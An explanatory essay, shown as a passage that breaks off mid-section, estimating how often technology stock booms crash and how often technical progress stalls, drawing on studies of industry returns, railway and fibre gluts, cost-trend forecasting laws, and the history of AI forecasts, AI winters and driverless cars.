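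Both replies have weaknesses. Richardson's argument is about volatility over the next two years, which volatility over the past year predicts only imperfectly. The comparison of crashes with booms is also slightly unfair, because a fall at any point in the two years counts as a crash, while a gain counts as a boom only if it remains at the end. Bigger swings would therefore add more crashes than booms.

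Goetzmann and colleagues found evidence that supports Richardson's view. They looked at industries whose share prices had doubled in a single year and measured their returns relative to the market over the next 12 months. Large losses were much more common than usual, but so were large gains.

Volatility probably explains a good part of the extra risk, but nobody has yet shown that it explains all of it. The cause makes little difference to a forecast of whether shares will crash, since about half of the industries whose share prices had doubled crashed either way. It matters more for interpreting a crash afterwards. A crash suggests that investors expected too much of the industry if they had paid too much for its shares, but it is weaker evidence of disappointment if the shares were simply volatile, in which case another boom could easily follow.

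### Starting from the technology

The studies discussed so far choose their cases by share price, so they leave out technologies whose shares never rose sharply. Other studies start with a list of technologies and then check what happened to the shares.

In *Two Centuries of Innovations and Stock Market Bubbles*, Sorescu, Sorescu, Armstrong and colleagues (2018) studied 51 major innovations introduced between 1825 and 2000. In 73% of cases, shares in the companies behind the innovation rose rapidly and then declined. The bubbles were larger for innovations that were more radical, received more publicity, or helped other products to grow, as smartphones did for apps. According to a press release from the journal's publisher, INFORMS (*A study of 175 years of stock market activity*, 2018), this was the first study to measure bubbles with statistical tests across a large set of innovations,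 whereas earlier researchers had mostly relied on hindsight.

The 73% is a share of innovations, and some of the other 27% may have had no boom at all. If so, more than 73% of the booms ended in a decline. However, a "decline" here can be smaller than 40%. The companies' shares on average beat the market between the start and the end of the bubble, so the declines did not wipe out the earlier gains, as most people would expect of a bubble. The 73% would be easier to interpret if we also knew how often the same tests find a bubble in companies with no major innovation.

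Goldfarb and Kirsch define a "bubble" more narrowly, as a large rise and fall in prices during which many inexperienced investors bought shares because of a popular story. They call any large rise and fall a "boom and bust episode". Their publisher's pages give two sample sizes, 58 and 88, and both are correct. Goldfarb and Kirsch developed their theory on 58 innovations, then tested it on 30 more recent ones, including the internet and liquid crystal displays.

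Their theory has four factors that make a bubble more likely:

- uncertainty about which businesses will make money from the technology, and how
- "pure-play" companies, whose fortunes depend on that one technology and whose shares the public can buy
- stories that lead many investors to the same hopeful belief
- novice investors

Early electric lighting shows how these factors can matter even when the technology is the same. Charles Brush amazed people in 1879 when he lit a public square in Cleveland with his arc lamps. Wealthy local businessmen financed his company and its offshoots through personal connections, and the shares rarely changed hands. About 40 dubious lighting companies tried to raise money in the city but got very little.

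London had a bubble in electrical shares, but Cleveland did not. The London stock exchange listed small companies and settled trades only every two weeks, so people could buy shares before they could pay for them. British electrical companies registered with £9 million of authorised capital in the first five months of 1882. That May, shares in the company selling Brush's system in Britain lost £600,000 of their value in three days.

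Radio had all the conditions for speculation. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America rose from $43 in January 1926 to $568 in September 1929, but were down to $15 in 1932. Insulin's effect on medicine was just as profound, but Goldfarb and Kirsch found no speculation in it. They found moderate speculation in the telephone and television, and none in some technologies where their theory had predicted it.

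This reasoning risks being circular. If an episode counts as a bubble only when novices and a popular story are present, bubbles will always involve novices and stories. The theory passes a real test only if the four factors also predict large rises and falls in price, whoever was buying. The definition also excludes booms that ended in a crash without novice investors, so the share of technologies with bubbles will be lower than the share with crashes.

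### Booms that needed something built

Warren and Gildea (2026) give the most recent and most pessimistic of the counts based on technologies. In *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, they report that three in four technology booms that required large physical construction ended in a bust, with share prices falling by a median of 58% within three years of their peak. The figures come from Gildea's study of nearly 800 technologies over three centuries, which identified some 200 construction booms. They published the summary in Exponential View, a newsletter whose sister publication sells analysis to investors.

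A high rate is plausible because companies that build railways or power stations must spend the money years before they know how many customers they will have. But the 75% depends on judging whether each case was a boom, whether it needed enough construction to count, and whether it ended in a bust. The summary gives no rules for these judgements. Its two named examples, British bicycle makers in the 1890s and American nuclear power in the 1970s, are such different industries that it is not obvious what single test would identify a bust in both.

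Share price records are also incomplete. Goldfarb and Kirsch found no comprehensive database that reached back to the introduction of the telephone or the steel industry, so they compiled some figures from old newspapers. A study covering three centuries must run into missing prices more often. Researchers then have to rely on written histories, and historians write more about disasters than about industries that grew steadily. If 150 of the 200 known booms ended in a bust, but another 50 ended quietly and were left off the list, the true rate would be 60%, not 75%.

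Gildea's count is the closest match to a boom in data centres, so it deserves some weight. But it deserves less than the industry study until its rules are as clear as that study's.

### Which figure to start from

| Study | Boom | Crash | Cases | Share that crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goetzmann | National market doubles in one year | Down by half one year later | 72 | 4% |
| Goetzmann | National market doubles in three years | Down by half five years later | 451 | 10% |
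| Goetzmann | National market doubles in one year | Down by half five years later | 72 | 15% |
| Goetzmann and colleagues | US market doubles in three years | Loses the whole gain within five years | 65 overlapping months | 15% |
| Greenwood and colleagues | US industry up 50% in two years | Falls 40% within two years | 168 | 20% |
| Greenwood and colleagues | Foreign industry up 100% in two years | Falls 40% within two years | 107 | 50% |
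| Greenwood and colleagues | US industry up 100% in two years | Falls 40% within two years | 40 | 53% |
| Sorescu and colleagues | No boom required, only a major innovation | Tests find a rapid rise and then a decline | 51 | 73% |
| Warren and Gildea | Technology boom that needs physical construction | "Bust", with no stated threshold | About 200 | About 75% |
| Greenwood and colleagues | US industry up 150% in two years | Falls 40% within two years | 15 | 80% |

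This table supports both the claim that most booms don't crash, which is usually about whole markets, and the claim that most do, which is usually about industries or technologies. A technology boom rarely involves a whole market, so the upper rows, which cover whole markets, are a poor starting point for most claims about technology booms.

If a technology industry's shares have doubled in two years and far outperformed the market, a reasonable starting estimate is that they have about a 50% chance of falling 40% within the next two years. This estimate comes from a clear rule, and data from other countries give nearly the same figure. However, it rests on few independent cases. Richardson estimates that the 48 industries in the American data move together so closely that they amount to about 20 independent ones. For an industry whose shares have risen by only half, the starting estimate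 should be closer to 20%.

Of the national markets that had doubled in a year, 4% were down by half after one year and 15% after five. The 50% figure covers only two years, so it is probably too low for judging a claim that shares "will not crash" this decade.

These rates are all for share prices. Railways and the internet both kept spreading after their shares crashed, so a 50% chance of a crash does not mean a 50% chance that a technology will stop improving or that people will stop adopting it.

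## How often the technology itself stops improving

Britain had 2,441 miles of railway in service in 1845, near the height of its best-known railway mania. Railway shares then fell for four years, but by 1860 the network had more than quadrupled, to 10,433 miles, according to the statistics in Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

### What companies built after the crash

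| Year | Miles in service | Revenue (£ million) | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1845 | 2,441 | 6.1 | 2,499 |
| 1848 | 5,345 | 9.8 | 1,833 |
| 1850 | 6,621 | 12.7 | 1,918 |
| 1855 | 8,280 | 20.5 | 2,476 |
| 1860 | 10,433 | 26.4 | 2,530 |

Companies' investment in British railways fell from more than £40 million in 1847 to about £7 million in 1851, but adoption did not stall. At first the companies opened track faster than traffic grew, so revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter. By 1860 it was slightly above its 1845 level, on a network four times the size.

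Part of this growth came from a backlog of lines that Parliament had already authorised. It authorised about 9,400 miles between 1844 and 1847, then only 8 miles in 1850. Companies never built about half of the mileage authorised in the 1840s, according to Odlyzko's paper *This Time Is Different*. They finished much of the rest because they had already spent so much that a small return seemed better than none. The track that opened before 1850 is therefore weak evidence of fresh demand, and the later growth is better evidence. During a third mania in the 1860s, companies extended the network from about 10,000 to 15,000 miles, and it peaked at about 20,000 around 1914, according to Odlyzko's *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (2024).

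British railway shares crashed in the 1830s, but investment continued. Shareholders had paid only a deposit and owed the rest in instalments, so construction spending peaked after the crash, in 1838 and 1839, at about 2% of the British economy each year. The network grew from 403 miles in 1836 to 2,044 in 1843. By the end of 1843, two of the main lines were both very profitable, an outcome John Stuart Mill had thought it absurd to expect.

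Quinn and Turner argue in *The Bubble Triangle*, the opening chapter of their book *Boom and Bust* (2020), that a bubble can do some good by financing projects more generously than an efficient market would. But the investors who provide the money may not benefit. In 1850 ordinary British railway shares paid an average dividend of 1.83%, while government bonds paid over 3%.

Something similar happened around 2000 to the internet's backbone, the long-distance cables that carry its traffic. Many people in the industry believed that traffic was doubling every three months, but Odlyzko found no hard data for this claim in *Internet growth myths*. Traffic was doubling about once a year. Over three years, the first rate multiplies traffic by 4,096 and the second by eight. Telecoms shares crashed when investors realised that existing capacity and capacity under construction far exceeded demand,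 according to Coffman and Odlyzko's *Growth of the Internet* (2001). One analyst estimated that traffic was only 5% to 15% of the backbone's fully provisioned capacity, according to Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery*.

Traffic on American backbones roughly doubled again in 2001 and in 2002. At that pace, traffic would have taken three to four years to fill the capacity in the analyst's estimate. But companies could also add capacity without laying more cable, because improved equipment could send 80 colours of light down one fibre, each carrying 10 gigabits a second. A single fibre could then carry 800 gigabits a second, while all the traffic on American backbones averaged about 300 in late 2002. This technical progress had made the glut worse, and investment stalled while both performance and adoption were growing fast.

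The cost of American nuclear electricity rose by a factor of two or three over the period charted by Farmer and Lafond (2015) in *How predictable is technological progress?*, and for several decades official and industry forecasts of it were too low by a factor of about three. Utilities ordered reactors in large numbers until the early 1970s, then cancelled more than 100 of them. From 1979 until the 2000s, they ordered no reactors that they went on to build. Growth in electricity demand had slowed and interest rates were high, but reactors were also getting more expensive.

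Nuclear power also had a backlog. The number of working American reactors peaked in 1990, more than a decade after the orders stopped, and their output tripled between 1980 and 2000 as operators learned to keep them running for more of the year. In 1985, output alone would have suggested a healthy, growing technology. The cost of each new plant was a better warning. Customers were still willing to pay for more railways and fibre after the crashes in those industries, but each additional reactor seemed to cost more than the last.

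### Perez's turning point

In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), the economist Carlota Perez built a general theory from cases like the railways. She writes, in a passage quoted by the technology newsletter Stratechery, that a technological revolution begins as "a small fact and a big promise". She divides each revolution into two periods. During installation, financiers invest in the new technology and its infrastructure, first cautiously and then in a frenzy. Deployment follows a crash and a "turning point", and the technology then spreads through the whole economy until progress levels off. On this theory a crash is almost a good sign, because it comes halfway through the revolution.

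She has five cases: the first factories and canals, steam and railways, steel and electricity, oil and cars, and computing. Roehner (2003) admired the book in a review but pointed out that a theory with more than a handful of adjustable parts could fit any five cases. He also found the evidence mostly qualitative. Deployment followed the crash in all five cases, but this is not conclusive, because if it followed only 55% of such crashes, five in a row would still happen by chance about one time in 20.

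A bigger problem is that Perez picked revolutions that had transformed the economy, so all of them had recovered from any crash along the way. Nuclear power, which boomed and then halted, is not on her list. Researchers also disagree about which revolutions to count and how many there were, and *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) surveys their answers.

The dates also involve judgement. Perez puts the turning point of the railway age in 1848–50. Odlyzko objects that she does not explain why the crash of the 1840s marks it, rather than the manias of the 1830s or the 1860s. An investor who knew the theory in 1837 would have had good reason to think the turning point had arrived, although the biggest crash was still to come.

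Perez's division is a reminder that wide use can follow a crash, but it doesn't show how likely that is. Roehner suggested adding many smaller revolutions, such as nylon or jet airliners. Researchers who study cost trends have done something similar, though for technical performance rather than adoption.

### Two laws of falling cost

In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright noticed that aeroplanes became cheaper to make as a factory made more of them. Workers got quicker, wasted less material and had better tools. Wright considered only better manufacture of a fixed design, as *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) points out, but later researchers applied his idea to whole technologies. Wright's law is

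C = C₁ × x^(−w)

where x is the total number of units anyone has ever made, C₁ is the cost of the first and w measures how fast people learn. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w). If w is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by 20%. The Ford Model T followed the law quite well for a time, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010).

Moore's law was originally about computer chips. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, observed in 1965 that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year, and in 1975 he changed this to every two years. In its general form, the law is that a technology's cost falls by a fixed share each year:

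C = C₀ × e^(−rt)

Here C₀ is the cost today, t is the number of years from now and r is the rate of improvement. If r is 0.10, the cost falls by about 9.5% a year and halves in seven years.

Falling costs are also common outside computing. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the costs of solar panels, polystyrene and even milk trended downward, though more slowly than those of information technology. The cost of a transistor fell by about 39% a year and that of hard-disk storage by 44%.

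A collapse in investment should slow progress under Wright's law, where progress depends on production, but not under Moore's law, where it depends only on time. Suppose that total production has been growing at a continuous rate of 30% a year and w is 0.32. If that growth continues, both laws forecast that costs will fall by 62% over the next ten years. If annual output instead stays flat from today, the forecast fall is still 62% under Moore's law but 36% under Wright's law.

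Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested these two laws and four others on 62 technologies. They fitted each law to the data up to a past date, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, but Moore's was close behind because production of nearly every technology had grown exponentially. When production grows exponentially, the two laws give the same forecast, with r equal to w times the growth rate of production. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), found that when one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar one in the same direction.

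Annual production rarely fell much in Nagy and colleagues' data. The data therefore include almost no technologies whose producers cut back sharply for years, which are the cases needed to tell the laws apart. These studies are good evidence that cost trends last while production is growing, but poor evidence that the trends would survive a long slump in investment.

### How quickly forecasts go wrong

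To illustrate how forecast errors grow over time, Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from home solar panels. Their best estimate for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a typical error of a factor of two in either direction. For 2030 it was 2 cents, with a typical error of a factor of five.

Farmer and Lafond worked out a formula for this growth. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with a trend: each year it moves by the average amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. A forecaster estimates the trend from the last m yearly changes and extends it τ years ahead. The average squared error, measured in units of the variance of the yearly shocks, is then

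(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks, which would accumulate even if the forecaster knew the true trend. The τ²/m term comes from estimating the trend from a limited record. It is smaller at first but grows faster, and the two terms are equal when the forecast horizon is as long as the record. For longer forecasts, most of the uncertainty is about the trend.

The method was tested on 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. The errors grew with the length of the forecast much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. A longer version of the formula, in which 63% of each year's shock carries over into the next, matched the errors well. Beyond about 11 years, there were signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

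For example, solar modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, after 33 years in which the price fell by about 10% a year, with shocks of about 15%. Extending that trend by 17 years gives 0.82 × e^(−1.7), or $0.15, in 2030. In the simple formula, τ + τ²/m is 17 + 289/33, or 25.8. (The first factor is close to 1 because the record is so long.) Multiplying the square root, 5.1, by 0.15 gives a standard deviation of 0.76 on the logarithmic scale. The price in 2030 would be no lower than in 2013 only if the forecast were too low by at least 1.7 on that scale, or 2.2 standard deviations, which has a probability of about 1%. With the carry-over, the standard deviation rises to 1.03 and the probability to 5%, the figure that Farmer and Lafond give.

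The same method gives the chance of a stall, if a stall means that the price falls at half its former pace or slower.

| Years after 2013 | Central forecast per watt | Typical error (factor) | Chance of half the former pace or slower | Chance of no fall at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.67 | 1.3 | 35% | 22% |
| 5 | $0.50 | 1.6 | 30% | 14% |
| 10 | $0.30 | 2.1 | 25% | 8% |
| 17 | $0.15 | 2.8 | 20% | 5% |

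A slow couple of years is therefore quite likely even if the trend has not changed. Solar prices rose for a few years in the 2000s, when raw materials became expensive, and then fell faster than ever. By 2024 modules on the world market cost roughly 10 cents a watt, or about 7 cents in 2013 money. The central forecast for 2024 was 27 cents, so prices had fallen much faster than the trend, though still within two standard deviations of it.

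The chance of a stall depends heavily on how noisy the trend is. Transistor costs fell so much each year, compared with their yearly shocks, that the formula gives less than a 2% chance of their falling at half the former pace or slower over ten years. Taking that figure literally would be a mistake, because the model assumes that the underlying trend never changes and so leaves out the possibility that engineers run into a physical limit.

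### Trends that broke

Most airliners stopped getting faster after the late 1950s. The Douglas DC-3 of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour, and the Boeing 707, which entered service in 1958, at about 560. If speeds had kept growing at the same rate, airliners would now fly at more than 13,000 miles an hour, but most still cruise at about the speed of the 707. Drag and fuel costs rise steeply near the speed of sound. Concorde flew at twice that speed from 1976 to 2003, so the barrier was as much economic as physical. Few passengers would pay to fly on it, and its sonic boom kept it from flying fast over most land. Airliners continued to get safer and use less fuel per seat.

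The clock speed of processors, which is the number of steps they take each second, rose quickly for longer. Intel's 8086 chip ran at 5 megahertz in 1978 and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3,800 in 2004, a rise of about 29% a year for 26 years. In 2024, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6,200 megahertz in short bursts, a rise of about 2.5% a year since 2004.

The cause was the end of Dennard scaling, a rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out in 1974. A transistor's power use is roughly its capacitance times the square of its voltage times its clock speed. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor k, the capacitance falls by k. They can then lower the voltage by k and raise the speed by k, so each transistor's power use falls by k². Since k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, the chip runs faster without getting hotter. But around 2005 engineers could no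 longer lower the voltage much, because transistors had begun to leak too much current when switched off. If they still raise the speed by k at a fixed voltage, each smaller transistor uses as much power as the larger one it replaced, and the heat from each square millimetre rises by k², which means it doubles with each generation of chips.

Intel had expected the Pentium 4's design to reach 10,000 megahertz. In 2004 it cancelled a 4,000-megahertz version and turned to putting several processors on each chip. Progress measured by the number of transistors per chip continued without a break, but programmers who had relied on faster clocks had to rewrite their software.

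A trend can also reverse. Farmer and Lafond note that the cost of building American coal-fired power stations fell for decades and then began to rise around 1980. In their data, the cost of nuclear power never had a falling trend.

### Why an early S-curve doesn't show its ceiling

People often reply to an exponential forecast that everything follows an S-curve in the end: growth is slow, then fast, then slow again as it nears a ceiling. That is usually true. The difficulty is finding the ceiling in time. The standard S-curve is

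y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

where L is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which y reaches half of it and k is the initial growth rate. Long before t₀, the curve is almost exactly L × e^(−kt₀) × e^(kt), which is a plain exponential. The early data reveal k and the product L × e^(−kt₀), but a low ceiling that is close and a high one that is further off can give the same product. Here are two curves that both start out growing at a continuous rate of 50% a year, one with a ceiling ten times as high as the other:

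| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.669 | 0.673 |
| 15 | 7.6 | 8.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 91 |
| 30 | 99 | 937 |

After ten years the exponential curve and the S-curve differ by 0.6%. Real measurements are much noisier than that, with yearly shocks of 15% for solar modules, so no statistical method could tell the curves apart. In year 15 the gap is still only 7%, and by the time it is obvious, the S-curve is already halfway to its ceiling. A forecaster who fits an S-curve in year 10 will get an estimate of the ceiling, L, that mostly reflects noise.

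Understanding how a technology works can predict its limits better than fitting a curve to its past progress. Aerodynamicists understood drag near the speed of sound before the 707 flew, and a coal plant that already turns a third of its heat into electricity can never become more than three times as efficient. But such a limit applies to one approach, and another may get past it, as jet engines did with the speed limit of propellers.

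### The many ends of Moore's law

In 1965 Moore projected his trend only ten years ahead. Engineers and journalists later predicted its end so often that the predictions became an industry joke. In 1999 the Intel researcher Paul Packan correctly warned in *Science* that chipmakers had no known solutions to several problems they would meet as transistors shrank below about 100 nanometres. Chipmakers then found some solutions. They stretched the silicon so that current flowed more easily, changed the insulating material, and from 2011 stood part of the transistor on end. In 2007 Moore expected his law to hold for another 10 to 15 years.

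That last forecast has been fairly accurate. Intel acknowledged in 2015 that its doublings were taking about two and a half years instead of two, and its next generation of chips arrived about three years late. In September 2022, Nvidia's Huang said Moore's law was dead, while Intel's chief executive said it still held.

Whether progress in chips had slowed by 2022 depends on the measure. A Pentium 4 of 2004 had 125 million transistors and Nvidia's H100 of 2022 had 80 billion, a doubling every 1.9 years. By that measure, progress had not slowed. But the H100 is also about seven times as large, so the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled only every 2.8 years.

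Early warnings that Moore's law would end were wrong about timing, mainly because forecasters could list the obstacles but not the inventions that would overcome them. That is a reason to discount forecasts that a trend will end because nobody yet knows how to continue it. It is a weaker reason to dismiss them all, since similar worries about heat proved correct for clock speed. People also remember the failed warnings because Moore's law lasted so long, and correct warnings about less famous trends would be harder to find.

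### What share of trends break

Neither Nagy and colleagues nor Farmer and Lafond count broken trends, so their data don't directly show how often improvement stops. Farmer and Lafond report several clear breaks in their records, but not enough to ruin the forecasts. They also found no statistically significant improvement in 13 of their original 66 technologies, or 20%. Most of these, such as crude oil, petrol and maize, never had an improving trend, so they are not examples of one breaking.

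Their formula gives an indirect estimate. A fairly typical technology in their table improved by about 7% a year, with shocks of about the same size, and had about 15 years of data. Such a technology has about an 18% chance of improving at half its former pace or slower over the next ten years. One in five is therefore a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that technical performance will stall within a decade, much lower than the 50% chance of a crash within two years for an industry whose shares have doubled. The estimate should be higher for noisy trends and lower for fast, steady ones.

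Some flaws in the data make this figure too high. Farmer and Lafond could not adjust for quality, so a television that cost the same but had a much better picture counts as no progress, and measurement errors look like real shocks. But the selection of technologies probably matters more, and it makes the figure too low. To enter Nagy and colleagues' database, a technology needed at least ten unbroken years of figures for both cost and production, in a unit that kept the same meaning throughout. Products that failed early seldom leave such records. Farmer and Lafond then excluded from their test the 13 technologies without significant improvement, which they could identify only from the complete records. These included nuclear electricity, the clearest case of a technology getting more expensive.

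Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies that remained. Farmer and Lafond checked that their results held up when they removed half of the technologies at random, but any random half would still be mostly chemicals. The chemical records come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so they end before the winter of 1973–74, when the price of oil, the raw material for many of those chemicals, roughly quadrupled.

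## AI's earlier booms and slumps, and the warnings that proved wrong

AI's history is a closer guide to its future than chemical prices are. Interest in AI and funding for it have fallen sharply twice, in the mid-1970s and from the late 1980s, in slumps that researchers call "AI winters". Since the 1950s, people have made confident claims about AI, both optimistic and pessimistic.

We can score both kinds of claim the same way, by checking whether what the speaker described happened by the date they gave and, if not, whether it happened later. For claims without a date, we can only check what happened next.

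### The first forecasts

In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion, a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, a computer would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. *1957 When Machines That Think, Learn, and Create Arrived* (2020), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, reprints the predictions.

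None of this happened by 1967. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the prediction instead of within the ten Simon and Newell had allowed. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem open since the 1930s, though not everyone would call it important.

In Rapaport and Simon's email exchange *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), Simon called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again. That is defensible as a judgement of where computers were heading, but the dates would have badly misled anyone who planned around them.

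Muehlhauser (2016), then a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts. Some were as bold as people remember. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an "explosive development in science" in 1978, and by 1970 he had moved the date to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

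Other forecasts look less foolish in context. In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within 20 years, but he also expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual jobs and face-to-face services. Minsky may never have made the most notorious forecast. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but he denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. The article had other problems, including calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

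Muehlhauser also found that not everyone shared this optimism. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. When Minsky offered bets in 1961 on what computers would eventually do, John Pierce of Bell Labs asked whether he would live long enough to see the result. Most early papers on AI gave no timetable.

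The earliest survey, from 1972, covered 67 British and American computer scientists. Only 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, while 32% expected them in 20 to 50 years and 42% thought they would take more than 50 years. The largest group was right that no such computers would exist before 2022.

Muehlhauser thinks he might have believed the hype if he had spent less than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly to optimists such as Simon and Minsky. With more than 40 hours, he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after 1965, when the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a critique that Muehlhauser found largely correct. He admits that this is a guess made with hindsight, but good arguments for doubt were available at the time.

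### What stalled in the 1970s

In the early 1970s Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill, who did not work on AI, to review the field. He spent two months on the survey, which the council published with replies from other scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill found respectable progress in practical automation and in computer models of the brain. He found very little progress in the work meant to connect the two, which aimed to build general-purpose "robots" that could see, converse or solve everyday problems.

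His main explanation was the "combinatorial explosion". If a program has ten options at each step, it faces 100 possible sequences after two steps and ten billion after ten. A computer ten times as fast can look only one step further. Even if computers doubled in speed every two years, each extra step would take almost seven years. Programs that worked on a table-top of toy blocks therefore failed on anything much larger. Successful programs avoided the problem because their programmers had supplied a lot of knowledge about one narrow task, such as working out the structure of chemicals.

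So the performance of general methods stalled, but specialised programs kept improving. In Britain, money for basic AI research dried up quickly after the Lighthill report, according to *Brain boxes*, an article for the Royal Society (Bushell, 2025). Disappointing results were one reason. Others were that the two main centres, Edinburgh and Sussex, wanted expensive American computers, and that Edinburgh's department was quarrelling over administration and computer time. In *What is science for?*, Agar (2020) found that the council had steered Lighthill early on, although it presented his report as independent.

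In the United States, the government stopped funding machine translation after a critical review in 1966. DARPA, the military research agency, later cut its support for AI because the field had produced little of clear military use, according to Phillips's 1999 MIT thesis, *If It Works, It's Not AI*. Yet Muehlhauser also cites a history by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, who remembered the decade from about 1975 as "boomtimes", when the promise of applications kept total funding up. The first AI winter was severe for basic research in Britain, but the field's total funding may not have fallen.

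Lighthill's own forecasts were better on general machine intelligence than on narrow tasks. He quoted scientists who had written to him in 1972 about an all-purpose machine intelligence in the 1980s and superhuman machines by 2000. He sided with those who thought it unrealistic to expect even a general system that could learn from a large body of knowledge before the end of the century, and he was right. But he also wrote that computer recognition of handwriting "appears completely out of reach", and by the late 1990s machines were reading millions of handwritten cheques a day. He declined to forecast beyond 2000 because he considered those years too uncertain, and few later sceptics have limited their claims so clearly.

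### Expert systems and the second winter

AI became a business in the 1980s through "expert systems", programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules taken from human specialists. One, R1, checked and completed orders for the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, and by 1986 it was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Muehlhauser found that the excitement of these years was mostly about useful, narrow products like R1, and rarely about human-level AI.

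Many developers ran their systems on Lisp machines, expensive computers built for Lisp, the main programming language of AI research. Phillips puts this market at $200 million in 1986, with 58% going to Symbolics and 13% to Lisp Machines Inc., which filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics cut the price of its machine from $140,000 to $40,000 over six years but went bankrupt in January 1993.

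General-purpose workstations from Sun Microsystems could now run Lisp well enough, and they sold for about half the price of a Symbolics machine. Both Lisp companies were also poorly managed, and Symbolics had signed ten-year leases on offices it turned out not to need. Investment in Lisp machines collapsed partly because computing as a whole was improving so quickly, much as better equipment had worsened the glut of optical fibre.

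Expert systems were also brittle, according to Senator (2026) in *Implications for AI Research*, meaning that they gave unreliable answers at the edge of what their rules covered. They could not learn, and collecting and updating the rules was expensive. Money for research and commercial projects fell from the late 1980s, but the technique survived as a feature of database software and other products that nobody called AI. A count of companies selling "AI" in 1995 would have missed this, so use of the technique probably stalled less than use of the label.

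Japan's Fifth Generation project belongs to the same boom. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described its aim as a machine that could "think, talk and respond to voice commands" within ten years. The project ran from 1982 to 1992 and cost ¥54 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993). It produced working parallel computers, but not the machine it had aimed for. Its head, Kazuhiro Fuchi, acknowledged criticism that "we have failed to achieve such grand goals", in a New York Times report reproduced by San José State University. The computer scientist Philip Treleaven viewed the project more favourably. In *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, he considered the research plan the most valuable result, which may be fair, although the project's supporters had promised more than a plan.

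Some people in the field had expected trouble. At a conference panel in 1984, near the height of the boom, the AI researcher Drew McDermott used the phrase "AI winter" and warned that expectations might be too high and could end in disaster. He gave no date, but the slump began about three years later.

### Driverless cars, late and never

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, the co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience driverless cars within five years. By 2017 Google's project had become a company called Waymo and was giving rides to volunteers around Phoenix, Arizona, usually with an employee behind the wheel. It opened rides without an employee to the general public there in October 2020. Brin was right if rides with an employee behind the wheel count, and otherwise about three years late.

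Bolder promises about self-driving cars did worse. In August 2016 Ford said it would have cars without steering wheels in large-scale ride-hailing service by 2021. The next month John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, said that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted more than a million Tesla robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of this happened on time. Ford closed down its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022, so its investors never got the service it had promised, although passengers elsewhere did eventually get driverless rides.

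In November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million driverless rides a week on city streets, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). In Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. But California had just barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and the company had paused freeway rides nationwide. By the end of the month it had also issued two safety recalls, one of which still had no fix, according to Carscoops's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026).

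Driverless taxis now exist, but they arrived several years later than their promoters said and operate on a smaller scale than they described. Waymo's weekly total in 2026 was about 3% of the roughly 16 million rides a week that Lyft alone provided in 2024. It would have been a mistake to conclude in 2021 that the technology had failed, or to rely on Zimmer's forecast in 2016.

### Marcus's wall

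*Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, a 2022 essay in Nautilus by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, is the best-known recent warning of a stall. In deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, networks of simple units learn patterns from large amounts of data. Marcus began with a failed forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. Marcus wrote that by 2022 it had not replaced a single radiologist.

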